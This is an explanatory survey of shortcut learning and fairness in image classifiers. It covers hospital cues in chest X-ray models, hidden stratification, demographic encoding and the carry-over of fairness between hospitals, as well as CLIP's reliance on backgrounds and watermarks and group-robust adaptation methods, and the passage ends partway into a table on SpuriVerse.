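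A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Most regions of an NIH image were also enough on their own to identify the source, so the network could do this without the token.

This shows only that the information is available. To test whether a pneumonia classifier uses it, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. Every cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

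| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The AUC on the two training hospitals rose when either hospital had more pneumonia than the other. If the only reason were that Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker, the AUC should have risen when Mount Sinai had more pneumonia and fallen when the other hospital did. The classifiers therefore almost certainly used signs of which hospital an image came from. The evidence that this made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana AUCs overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

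Training a classifier for a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

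### Hip fractures and the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They computed features with a network pretrained on everyday photographs, then fitted simple classifiers to predict fracture and 19 other variables. Five of those 19 described the patient, such as age or a recent fall, and 14 described how the hospital handled the scan, such as the scanner model or whether the doctor marked the order as a priority.

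The features predicted all 20 variables better than chance, with an AUC of 0.78 for fracture and 1.00 for the scanner model. Most of the other variables were associated with fracture, so the classifier could have used them as cues. The hospital variables known when the scan was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 on their own, and adding the image didn't improve on this.

To test whether the fracture classifier depended on such cues, Badgeley and colleagues ran it, unchanged, on successive test sets in which the patients without fractures resembled those with fractures in more and more ways.

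| How they chose the patients without fractures | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched by all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched by all patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

With full matching, the classifier did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching may also have selected patients whose hips are harder to read, such as frail people who had fallen. But a classifier that recognised fractures should still have beaten chance on these patients, so this classifier seems to have relied almost entirely on the circumstances of the scan.

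Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another group's hip fracture model, which had an AUC of 0.99 on both random and matched patients. Its dataset recorded fewer variables for matching patients, so the test was less strict, but the near-perfect score makes heavy dependence on cues other than the fracture unlikely. The weaker model may have relied more on spurious features because it used general-purpose features and images reduced to 299×299 pixels, in which a thin fracture line could be hard to see.

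### Chest drains and other hidden subgroups

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, and Zech and colleagues note that drains are visible in many of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax. A classifier may learn to detect the drain, which is much easier to see than a small pneumothorax. It would then work best on patients who have already been diagnosed.

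Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) separated pneumothorax cases with a drain from those without one. Suppose 80% of the cases have a drain, and a classifier finds 95% of those but only 55% of the rest. It then finds 87% of all cases but misses nearly half of the untreated patients. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) calls this failure hidden stratification and notes that the differences in performance can exceed 20%.

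A classifier may perform worse on patients without drains because it relies on the drain or because untreated pneumothoraces tend to be smaller. If it often reports a pneumothorax in patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have a drain, the size of the pneumothorax can't explain these errors. A more direct test would be to edit the drain out of an image and see whether the prediction changes, provided the editing leaves no traces.

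COVID-19 classifiers had a similar weakness. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that networks may use the tokens in chest X-rays as shortcuts, according to the summary in *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024). A token gives some information about where and how an X-ray was taken but none about the lungs, so a classifier that depends on it should do worse at a hospital with different tokens.

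A drop in performance on new data can also have other causes, and it can occur within a single hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on its original test set and 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The second set covered a longer period, up to January 2022, during which patients, treatment and the virus may all have changed.

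### Underdiagnosis and the recognition of race

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) examined how often classifiers label an ill patient as having "no finding", an error that can delay treatment. According to *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a review of 63 studies, the classifiers underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients of low socioeconomic status more often than men, white patients and patients of high socioeconomic status in three large collections of chest X-rays.

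A year later, Gichoya and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from chest X-rays, neck X-rays and chest CT scans. According to Wang and colleagues, the AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, and the networks succeeded even with low-quality or partial images. Researchers couldn't identify what in the images made this possible.

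The two findings suggested that disease classifiers might recognise race and use it as a shortcut, much as the pneumonia classifiers used the hospital, but neither study showed that they do. The first measured errors without identifying their cause, and the second tested networks trained to recognise race, which disease classifiers are not trained to do.

### Other explanations for an error gap

Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) replied that differences in prevalence, label quality and sampling can produce the same gaps. Simple examples show how each could do this even when the classifier does not use race.

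The label "no finding" means that a patient has none of many different diseases, so how often a classifier wrongly gives it to ill patients depends on which diseases a group has. Suppose a classifier wrongly clears 5% of patients with fluid around the lungs and 30% of patients with a small nodule. In a group where 80% of the ill patients have fluid and 20% have a nodule, it wrongly clears 10% of them. In a group where the shares are 40% and 60%, it wrongly clears 20%. The second group's error rate is twice as high, even though the error rate for each disease is the same in both groups.

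Software usually extracts the labels from radiologists' reports and makes mistakes. If 10% of the "ill" labels in one group belong to healthy patients, even a perfect classifier appears to miss 10% of that group's illnesses. Label errors can also hide a real gap between groups. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in one group and the classifier learns to do the same, it will look accurate on those patients.

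Sampling can affect how many ill patients a classifier misses in each group, because groups may get X-rays at different stages of illness. Suppose ill patients' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the classifier reports illness when the score is above 1. If ill patients average 2 in one group and 1.5 in another, because the second group gets X-rays earlier in the disease, the classifier misses 16% of ill patients in the first group and 31% in the second.

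*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker et al., 2023) points out that a network can encode an attribute without using it. For example, a network might have one feature that measures signs of illness and another that indicates the patient's sex. If the final layer gives the second feature a weight of zero, that feature has no effect on the diagnosis, even though a researcher can read the patient's sex from it perfectly. Some encoding is also unavoidable when an attribute affects the disease. Older people more often have enlarged hearts, so a feature that measures heart size reveals something about age.

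An observational audit compares groups as they are, so it can't separate these explanations on its own. Statistical adjustment can help when the other factors are recorded. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification of regions* (2025) adjusted for the links between race, age, breast density and lesion appearance in mammograms. After this adjustment, race had no significant association with missed abnormalities, but architectural distortion, a visible disturbance of the breast tissue, still raised the risk. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a racial gap, but an audit that looked only at race could have attributed the effect of another factor to race.

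A performance gap is harder to interpret when the patients and the source of the images change together. Wu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *Test-fairness deep learning with influence score*, trained a skin lesion classifier on images mainly from South Korea and found that it did much worse on an international collection. They warn that such a gap isn't definitive evidence of bias against a group, because the collections also differ in other ways.

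Findings on the causes of these gaps also conflict. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which chest X-ray classifiers performed significantly differently for women and men as the sex ratio of the training set changed. In another study, on brain scans, the model performed about as well on a group with few training images as on one with many. A third tested whether breast tissue in the image explains the gap between the sexes on chest X-rays, and the results didn't support that explanation.

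### Removing demographic information

Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who also built SubpopBench, ran the largest of these studies. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) used about 850,000 chest X-rays from six datasets in the United States, Spain and Vietnam, along with smaller collections of skin and retinal images. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR alone, one for each combination of four labels ("no finding", fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart), four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random seeds.

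They measured two things for each model:

1. *Encoding.* They froze the features of the disease classifier and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the demographic attribute from them. A higher AUC means that the features contain more information about it.
2. *The fairness gap.* This is the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients that the classifier misses. For age, for example, they compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 to 100.

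The features of standard models contained substantial information about all four attributes. The fairness gap was as large as 30 percentage points between age groups on chest X-rays and 43 points on retinal images, but under 2 points on skin images. Models whose features encoded more information about an attribute also had larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of label and attribute that Yang and colleagues highlight.

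They also tested whether differences in prevalence could account for the gaps, by resampling the test set so that disease was equally common in every combination of age and race. Some gaps shrank, such as the racial gap for "no finding", but significant gaps remained. This partly addresses one of the objections, but not errors in the labels or differences in how ill the patients were.

The correlation between encoding and unfairness doesn't prove that the models used the attribute, because some third property, such as how strongly a model fits its training hospital, could increase both. A better test is to remove the information and see whether the gap closes. DANN, one of the six methods, tries to remove the information by training a second network to guess the patient's group from the features, while the main network learns features that make the guess fail.

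When detecting an enlarged heart, standard models had a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest patients. Both DANN and Group DRO could close this gap with a similar overall AUC. DANN's success supports the idea that demographic information contributed to the gap. But Group DRO reweights groups without directly removing information about them, so its success shows that a gap can close for other reasons. DANN may also remove disease information that correlates with age.

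Closing the gap made the models worse in ways that the AUC doesn't measure. For "no finding" and fluid around the lungs, fairer models had lower average precision and F1 scores, both of which depend on how many positive predictions are correct. For "no finding", calibration also differed more between groups. Yang and colleagues warn that equalising error rates can make a classifier worse for everyone, since a gap also disappears if the better-served group loses accuracy.

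Other comparisons are less favourable to such methods. Xu and colleagues describe a benchmark of ten methods on nine medical datasets in which none was significantly better than the baseline. One possible reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues plotted the best trade-offs among very many trained models, some of which may have done well by chance.

All these methods need demographic labels in training, except one general-purpose method that averages a model's weights over time. Wang and colleagues instead distorted chest X-rays with random rotations, shearing, scaling and a fisheye effect. This made it harder for a network to recognise demographic attributes, and disease classifiers trained on the distorted images encoded less about them. In relative terms, differences in error rate fell by 22% between the sexes and 14% between age groups, but by only 5% between racial groups.

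### Whether fairness carries over to other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the models trained on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, on the other five chest X-ray datasets. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less consistently. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax, with patients grouped by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5.

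To see where a new gap comes from, let G be the difference in error rate between groups 1 and 2, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in each group's error rate at the new hospital. Then

G_new = G_home + Δ₁ − Δ₂

A model with no gap at the hospital where it was trained therefore stays fair at a new hospital only if both groups' error rates change equally. In one example, a model trained on CheXpert, from Stanford, labelled ill women and ill men healthy at rates that differed by only 0.1 points. On the Boston X-rays, the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points. The formula doesn't explain why women were more affected, but it shows why training for equal error rates at the original hospital isn't enough, since that training doesn't control the changes in error rates, Δ₁ and Δ₂.

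Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model when a developer has data only from their own hospital. They considered only models whose overall AUC was close to that of the best standard model, and judged each rule by how much the chosen model's fairness gap at other hospitals exceeded the smallest gap among the candidates. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the demographic attribute worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the developer's own hospital. Among the training methods, DANN gave the smallest gaps at other hospitals.

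A small performance gap between patient groups at the training hospital may not carry over to another hospital, plausibly because it can result from two effects that cancel out. For example, a shortcut may favour one group while clearer images favour the other, and another hospital may change only one of these effects. A model that contains little demographic information has less of a shortcut for a change of hospital to disrupt.

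The evidence for the rule is weaker than its P value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. The comparison covers 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute, and a rank-sum test on 42 pairs of results can't produce a P value nearly that small. The test appears to compare the 1,000 bootstrap resamples instead. If so, drawing more resamples would shrink the P value further without adding any data. The 42 results also share five datasets. Only one of these, CheXpert, records race, so every external result on race comes from a single hospital system.

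The rule also assumes that the attribute has no legitimate role in the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex directly affects risk. A breast cancer classifier that ignored sex would lose useful information.

### Tools that search for shortcuts

Hospitals increasingly build classifiers on top of large pretrained networks, and a shortcut in the pretrained features can affect every classifier built on them. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 shortcut-detection methods in one software package. Most need only the features, so an auditor can use them on a model whose internal workings are not public. The researchers ran 13 of the methods on features from general image networks and from two networks pretrained on medical images, RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP.

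The first test used artificial features with a planted shortcut of known strength. When there was no shortcut, three of the methods still detected one every time. Four others never detected a shortcut, because they depend on training behaviour or predictions that the artificial data lacked. Requiring at least seven of the 12 applicable methods to agree eliminated the false positives while still detecting strong shortcuts.

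On real chest X-rays, the results were less clear.

| Dataset | Attribute | Methods that raised an alarm, out of 13 | Without the three unreliable methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| CheXpert | Age, race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Age, race | 5 | 2 |

Cajas and colleagues conclude that demographic information is detectable in both datasets, whether or not the network was pretrained on medical images. But no result on MIMIC-CXR reached the seven alarms that their artificial test required for strong agreement. For each network, the same methods raised an alarm for age as for race, although the two attributes have little in common. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to yes-or-no thresholds, which hide differences in strength.

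The package also defines a shortcut as information about the attribute that remains in the features once the label is known, so the network with a feature for sex has a shortcut even though it doesn't use that feature. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and the next step would be to test whether changing the attribute changes the diagnosis. The paper itself confuses detecting an attribute with using it for diagnosis when it says that scanner identity predicted hip fracture with perfect accuracy in earlier work. Badgeley and colleagues could perfectly predict the scanner from the image.

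An automated auditor can also alter the images and measure the effect. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes a system in which a language model prompts the user for where a classifier will be used, selects suitable distortions, runs the tests and writes a report. The system changes only one property at a time, so a drop in accuracy shows directly that the classifier depends on that property.

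Researchers tested an auditing system on a melanoma classifier that had done very well in a 2020 competition. Modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas the classifier found from 59% to 47%. Its AUC fell by more than 15% on photographs from other hospitals. Those photographs differed in lighting, as the auditing system had predicted, but also in framing and background, so the drop doesn't confirm any single cause.

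Retraining with the distortions the system recommended recovered only 15% to 25% of the performance lost at new sites. Kuhn and Buettner evaluated their own system, and its written report needs checking too. According to the report, the melanoma classifier would miss every third melanoma in typical clinic lighting, but it missed 41% before the brightness changed and 53% after.

### Monitoring after deployment

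A classifier that passes an audit can still fail later if the hospital changes its equipment or begins to see different patients. Regulators in the United States and Europe require manufacturers to monitor medical devices in use. Yang and colleagues report that, as of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require a test at an outside hospital before approval.

A deployed model's accuracy is hard to monitor because new images arrive without confirmed diagnoses. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested whether software could instead detect a change in the images. They used 130,486 retinal images from several hospitals and a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The classifier found 66% of the cases that need referral, with a range of 50% to 79% across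 ethnic groups. The lowest figure comes from 261 test images of Native American patients. If cases that need referral are as common in this group as in the whole test set, only about 37 of these images show one, so the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

Koch and colleagues simulated changes by restricting the new images to one subgroup, such as patients with other eye diseases. The most successful detector was a classifier trained to distinguish the original images from the new ones. If it does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two sets must differ.

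| Simulated change | Images used to train the detector | Share of changes detected, with 500 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Images of worse quality than any in the original data | 100 | 100% |
| A change in the mix of image quality | 500 | 100% |
| Only patients with other eye diseases, or only patients without them | 500 | 100% |
| Only one sex | 30,000 | 79% |

Changes towards small ethnic groups were also easy to detect, because their images were unusual in the original data. Detecting a change towards Latin American patients, who made up most of the original data, took about 2,000 training images. These were complete changes to a single subgroup, and a gradual change in a real hospital would probably take more images to detect.

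A detected change also isn't necessarily harmful. The classifier found 66% of referable cases in both women and men, so a change in the sex ratio would have had little effect on how many cases it missed. A shift from patients without other eye diseases to patients with them would have raised the share of cases found from 58% to 82%, while lowering specificity from 98% to 96%. After an alarm, a hospital therefore still has to obtain diagnoses for a sample of the new images and measure the error rate in each group.

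## Tests of large pretrained image models

Classifiers may fail on minority groups because they have seen too few examples. The Waterbirds training set, for instance, has only 56 waterbirds on land. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images, which probably include many more such birds. Training on far more images helps in some tests, but even models trained on billions of images do worse when the background is unusual or a watermark is misleading.

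### Zero-shot classification

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector v and one that turns a text into a vector u. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The model can then classify images without any training on the task, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. A researcher writes a description for each label, such as "a photo of a landbird", and the classifier picks the label whose description has the highest cosine similarity to the image:

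ŷ = argmax_i (v · u_i) / (‖v‖ ‖u_i‖)

With two labels, this is a linear classifier whose weights are the difference between the two text vectors after each is scaled to length 1. The wording of the descriptions determines these weights, whereas last-layer retraining learns them from labelled images.

Captions usually name the main subject and leave out the background. If most photographs captioned as landbirds have land in the background, the vector for "a photo of a landbird" can be close to both landbirds and land backgrounds, as Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration*. A larger collection of images doesn't prevent this if the birds appear on the same backgrounds.

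### Zero-shot results on Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of CLIP with different image networks. Ye and colleagues tested some of the same versions. The table shows zero-shot worst-group accuracy, with the smallest network first.

| Image network | Waterbirds, Zhu | Waterbirds, Ye | CelebA, Zhu | CelebA, Ye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
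| ResNet-50 | 54.2% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.0% | 27.5% | – | 68.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 26.5% | 27.6% | 27.0% | 74.0% |

On Waterbirds, the largest network classifies only about a quarter of its worst group correctly, although its average accuracy is about 88% in both papers. On CelebA, the two papers' results for this network differ by 47 points, most likely because they worded the descriptions differently. When Zhu and colleagues added the attribute to each description, as in "a photo of a waterbird on land", the network's worst-group accuracy rose from 27.0% to 66.9% on CelebA but fell slightly on Waterbirds, from 26.5% to 25.4%.

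A low score on waterbirds on land could also mean that "waterbird" is a poor description, whatever the background. *From What to How* (2025) found that ambiguous words, such as "crane", often mislead CLIP. Comparing the same kind of bird on both backgrounds separates the two explanations. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP was right on 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land, so the unusual background lowered accuracy by 18.2 points. For landbirds, it lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The worst-group accuracy of 70.1% is far above the figures in the table, so a zero-shot result is hard to interpret without knowing the exact model and descriptions used.

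Ye and colleagues try to reduce this dependence on wording by choosing templates separately for each image. Their method starts with many templates, such as "a photo of a …", and measures the gap each one produces between the labels most and least similar to the image. It then averages the predictions of the templates with the largest gaps. Across five image-text models, mean worst-group accuracy rose from 36.7% to 44.9% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 80.6% on CelebA. But a template may also produce a large gap because of the image's background. For one model, ALIGN, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 50.0% to 47.0%.

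### Animals on unusual backgrounds

For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues built a test from natural photographs instead of composites like those in Waterbirds. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from the wildlife-sightings website iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand.

To build the CounterAnimal dataset, researchers ran one CLIP model on photographs of animals, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background went into the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background went into the hard group. The dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on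 snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

The table shows 7 of the 21 CLIP models in the 2024 results. Each pretraining collection's name indicates its approximate size, from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs.

| Image network | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to select the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
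| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

All 21 models lost at least 9 points. Training on five times as much data from the same source reduced the drop by less than 2 points. DataComp-1B is smaller than LAION-2B but more carefully filtered, and training the same network on it instead reduced the drop by 6.6 points. Larger networks also lost less, with the drop among models trained on LAION-2B falling from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14.

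Part of that improvement comes from higher overall accuracy, which leaves less room for a drop. On the scale that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy on the line, the gap between easy and hard photographs shrinks by 23%, from 0.54 to 0.42, compared with 47% when the gap is measured in percentage points.

The background may not be the only cause of the drop, because an animal's surroundings often vary with what it is doing. The selecting model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. A vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps partly hidden. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop on CounterAnimal to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied a method meant to isolate the animal from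 its background. The gap hardly changed for some models, staying at about 10% for one and 6% for another, so reliance on the background can't fully explain the gap.

### How the selecting model affects who looks robust

Wang and colleagues report that classifiers trained on ImageNet were more robust on CounterAnimal than CLIP models, the reverse of what earlier tests had found. But they chose CounterAnimal's photographs using the errors of a CLIP model, which favours models that make different errors.

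Suppose models A and B both lose μ points on average when the background changes, their losses vary equally between animals, and the correlation between their losses is ρ. If the relation is linear, B's expected loss on an animal where A loses d points is

μ + ρ(d − μ)

With μ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, B loses only 17.5 points on average on the animals where A loses 30. The two models are equally robust over all animals, but B looks far more robust on these because they were selected with A. Selecting the animals with B would reverse the result.

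The CLIP results fit this pattern. The model used for selection has the largest drop of the 21 models, at 30.2 points. The same kind of network trained on other collections drops 22.2 to 24.2 points. ImageNet classifiers probably have even less in common with the model used for selection, so their smaller drops show that they don't share all of CLIP's weaknesses, but don't show that they are more robust in general.

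Wang and colleagues point out that older tests have the opposite bias, because researchers built them around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. *From What to How* found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but its test images included 50 artifacts already known from ImageNet. Choosing the backgrounds before running any model would make the comparison fairer. Researchers still use CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, trains on CounterAnimal's usual backgrounds and tests on the unusual ones.

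### A watermark that suggests a cardboard box

Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested whether classifiers use this watermark as a cue. They made a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a transparent watermark with the Chinese word for "shortcut" to every image in the ImageNet validation set. None of the cartons in the original validation set had a watermark.

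| Model | Training data | Accuracy, no watermark | Change in accuracy | Change in mean probability of "carton" | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised ImageNet | 60.1% | −17.3 | +4.91 | +52 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +0.43 | +30 |
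| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 76.5% | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +0.03 | +16 |

The changes are in percentage points. With the watermark, every model, including the CLIP models, became less accurate overall but more accurate on cartons. Li and colleagues found that carton photographs in the LAION collections also have watermarks, which could explain why training on billions of images didn't remove the shortcut.

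The overall drop in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on this shortcut. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 4 points while its average probability of "carton" hardly changed, so most of the new errors must have another cause. The watermark may obscure the object or suggest other classes. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affect many ImageNet classes besides cartons. Accuracy on cartons is a more specific measure, and by it CLIP relies on the watermark less than the networks trained only on ImageNet do. But ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the difference between +12 and +16 points is only two images.

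### When fixing one cue worsens another

The second row of the table shows that training on stylised images, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, raised the watermark's effect on cartons from 40 to 52 points, a difference of six images. Li and colleagues compare this to the game of Whac-A-Mole, since suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. With the watermark, this network's accuracy was only 42.8%, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50, so its smaller overall drop of 17.3 points is misleading.

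*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reproduced the effect under more controlled conditions. It added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds. In the training data, the background matched the label 95% of the time and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. Training with edited backgrounds lowered accuracy on the group with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training with edited watermarks lowered accuracy on the group with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%.

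This can happen even if the network doesn't give the remaining cue any more weight. In the two-cue model from the theory section, the bird's outline has a weight of 2.20 and the background 2.94. A watermark that is right 90% of the time would add a third cue with a weight of 2.20. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 2.94, and the classifier is right. Removing the background shortcut brings the total to zero, so the classifier has to guess.

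Worst-group accuracy can miss this trade-off, because the worst group is usually the one where every cue is misleading. Li and colleagues therefore also measure accuracy separately on images where only one cue is misleading. Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, uses a different type of image editing for each known shortcut. It doesn't need labels for individual images, but it does require knowing which types of shortcut to correct.

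### Adapting a model without group labels in training

Fitting a new linear layer to CLIP's features takes little compute, but the standard way of doing it can reduce worst-group accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 54.2% zero-shot to 7.9% with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, but rose from 26.5% to 65.9% with ViT-L/14.

Their method, Project-Probe-Aggregate, keeps CLIP's networks fixed and has three steps:

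1. *Project.* Remove from each image's features the part that lies along the text vectors of the class names. If Z is the matrix of these vectors, this means multiplying the features by I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z. A linear classifier trained on what remains has little direct information about the bird, so it relies more on the background.
2. *Probe.* Treat the images this classifier gets wrong as minority images, which gives two inferred groups per label. Train a second linear layer to predict the group, adding τ ln(group share) to each group's score during training, where τ is a setting close to 1.
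3. *Aggregate.* Sum the weights of the groups that share a label, which leaves one set of weights per label.

The term added in the second step corrects for group size. With τ = 1 and the true Waterbirds groups, it lowers the score for waterbirds on land by 4.1 relative to landbirds on land, so the layer has to learn higher scores for waterbirds on land. The sum in the third step can also remove the background's effect on the prediction. If each group's weights consist of a bird part plus a background part, the background parts add up to the same total for both labels and cancel out.

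This classifier doesn't in general minimise the average error over equally weighted groups, although Zhu and colleagues claim it does. The classifier that minimises this error adds the image's likelihoods under each label's groups, while summing the scores in effect multiplies them. Suppose the likelihoods are 0.90 and 0.001 for the two waterbird groups and 0.05 and 0.049 for the two landbird groups. Adding them favours "waterbird", by 0.901 to 0.099, but multiplying them favours "landbird", by 0.0025 to 0.0009.

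The experimental results are nevertheless good. The table shows worst-group and average accuracy, all from the 2025 paper.

| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear layer | 7.9% / 93.5% | 11.9% / 94.7% | 65.9% / 97.6% | 28.3% / 94.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 61.7% / 90.6% | 60.2% / 79.9% | 83.6% / 97.3% | 75.6% / 93.3% |
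| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 84.3% / 88.3% | 91.1% / 92.1% | 87.2% / 94.6% | 90.4% / 91.0% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 75.1% / 83.8% | 84.1% / 89.5% | 90.8% / 96.4% | 88.3% / 91.2% |

With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the correction for group size produced most of the gain. Worst-group accuracy was 54.4% without the correction and 81.6% without the projection. Using the true groups instead of the inferred ones raised worst-group accuracy only from 84.3% to 86.8%, although just 44% of the images the method identified as minority images belonged to the worst group. But Zhu and colleagues chose their models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the method still needs group labels for that set.

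Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tested a method called MARLA without group labels, choosing its settings by worst-class accuracy. For images, they used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, not CLIP. MARLA gives held-out images more weight when the network assigns a low probability to their true label, then finds the few directions in which the features of these images vary most. It corrects the classifier's scores only along those directions, which limits how much it can overfit. Under these conditions, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven image, text and tabular datasets. One of the five was CelebA, where its average accuracy was 95.2%, so the improvement didn't require a large loss in average accuracy.

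### SpuriVerse

Image-language models such as GPT-4o answer questions about images in words, so their spurious correlations can involve more than a few fixed labels. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) looked for such correlations among GPT-4o's errors on existing multiple-choice tests.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All questions from the source tests | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
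| GPT-4o attributed the error to a spurious correlation | 1,717 |
| Human reviewers agreed | 194 |
| A test on generated images supported it | 124 |

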